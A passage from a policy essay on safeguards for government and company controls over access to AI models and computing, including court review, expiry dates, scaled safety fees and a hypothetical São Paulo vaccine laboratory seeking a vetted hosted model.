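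A right to compute could interfere with a duty to serve customers. Montana's act covers any rule that limits how the owners of computing resources, or people they invite, normally use them. A cloud company could argue that a state law forcing it to accept customers restricts the use of its own machines and must therefore pass the act's strict test.

### Safeguards within the controls

Some safeguards are easy to adopt. Officials can publish the standard that a model or customer must meet while keeping the test questions secret. They can also give refused applicants written reasons, which let applicants fix the problem or dispute the decision and make it harder for officials to change their explanation later.

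If permission is presumed once a review deadline passes, as it was for American drugs after 1938, officials can't block a model by doing nothing. But an office that can review ten models a month and receives fifteen will let five through unexamined, and a developer could improve its chances by applying at a busy time. Presumed permission makes sense where a mistake is easy to reverse, as with a hosted model. Where a mistake is hard to reverse, as when a developer publishes weights, a missed deadline could instead send the case to a judge or a second team of reviewers.

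Expiry dates serve the same purpose for emergency orders. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. If such orders expired after 14 days unless a court renewed them, the Commerce Department would have had to defend this one before a judge by June 26. An order could lapse while the danger continues, perhaps because the evidence is classified, so the judge would need the power to review it in private.

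Court review also has to cover every law that officials might use. The Center for American Progress wants its proposed safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used", including to open-weight models. Officials issued the June order under export law, which limits ordinary court challenges, so safeguards that applied only to a new AI licence would not have covered it.

A company's duty to pay for safety checks can grow with its size, so that it doesn't face the full cost at once. Suppose a full safety assessment costs $2 million. A government could charge each developer 2% of its spending above $50 million, up to the full $2 million, and pay the rest itself. A company that spent $51 million would owe $20,000. The assessment would be equally thorough for everyone, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

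Separating the body that monitors computing from the body that denies access would make it harder to single out opponents. The monitor would hold the usage records and report only that a customer had passed a legal limit. The body that denies access would need a stated reason, and preferably a court order, to learn more. Too strict a separation can be dangerous. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, barriers between American intelligence officers and criminal investigators kept some of them from sharing what they knew about the hijackers. An emergency exception would help if officials had to report each use to a court afterwards.

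### A vaccine laboratory in São Paulo

Suppose a university laboratory in São Paulo is developing a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus. It wants to use a hosted American model that answers detailed questions about viruses only for vetted customers. The developer accepts only American institutions, and US officials must approve any foreign user.

| Measure | Effect for the laboratory | Safety risk it adds |
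|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Little, because it needs an American or European partner and still lacks the model | Low, since the operator knows its users |
| Guaranteed compute share | Some, if the scheme covers Brazil and an open-weight model is good enough | Others could pool shares for dangerous work |
| Right to compute | None | Weakens state safety rules |
| Duty to serve | Large, if it covers foreign customers | The developer may have to serve someone it distrusts |
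| Published criteria and written reasons | Shows what evidence to supply | Shows impostors what to fake |
| Presumed permission after a deadline | A quick answer | Unchecked access to dangerous knowledge |
| Court review | Some, if foreigners or the developer can sue | A judge may misunderstand the danger |
| Expiry dates | Some, if a temporary order is the obstacle | A justified limit may lapse |
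| Duties scaled to size | Lower fees | Low if the checks stay the same |
| Separate monitor | Keeps its research records from the officials who decide | Slower response to misuse |

Measures that supply computing power do little for the laboratory because it mainly lacks permission. An American partner could apply to NAIRR, and Besiroglu and colleagues want public computing to favour work that companies neglect, such as models for neglected tropical diseases. But the Brazilian staff couldn't use the resources from São Paulo. NAIRR's rule that results must be public might also not suit some research on dangerous viruses.

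The laboratory would not need anyone's approval to use an open-weight model, but models with the most dangerous biological abilities are the hardest to justify publishing. The laboratory might also struggle to run the model, because Brazilian buyers have needed an American licence for advanced chips since November.

A duty to serve would help most with the developer's refusal, but the laboratory would still need the government's approval. It therefore also needs published criteria that a foreign university can meet. These could include named users, proof that the building is secure enough for the virus, and approval from the university's biosafety committee. The developer could then relax its filters for that virus alone, keep logs, and renew the permission each year.

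Requests should not be approved automatically when officials miss the deadline, because nobody can take back instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A second reviewer should instead decide within a week or two. The hardest part would be checking the documents. An American official can easily telephone a biosafety office in Boston but may not know whom to trust in São Paulo, so the scheme would work best if Brazil's own regulator vouched for Brazilian laboratories. Even good scientists would still be left out if the American government distrusted their country's regulator.
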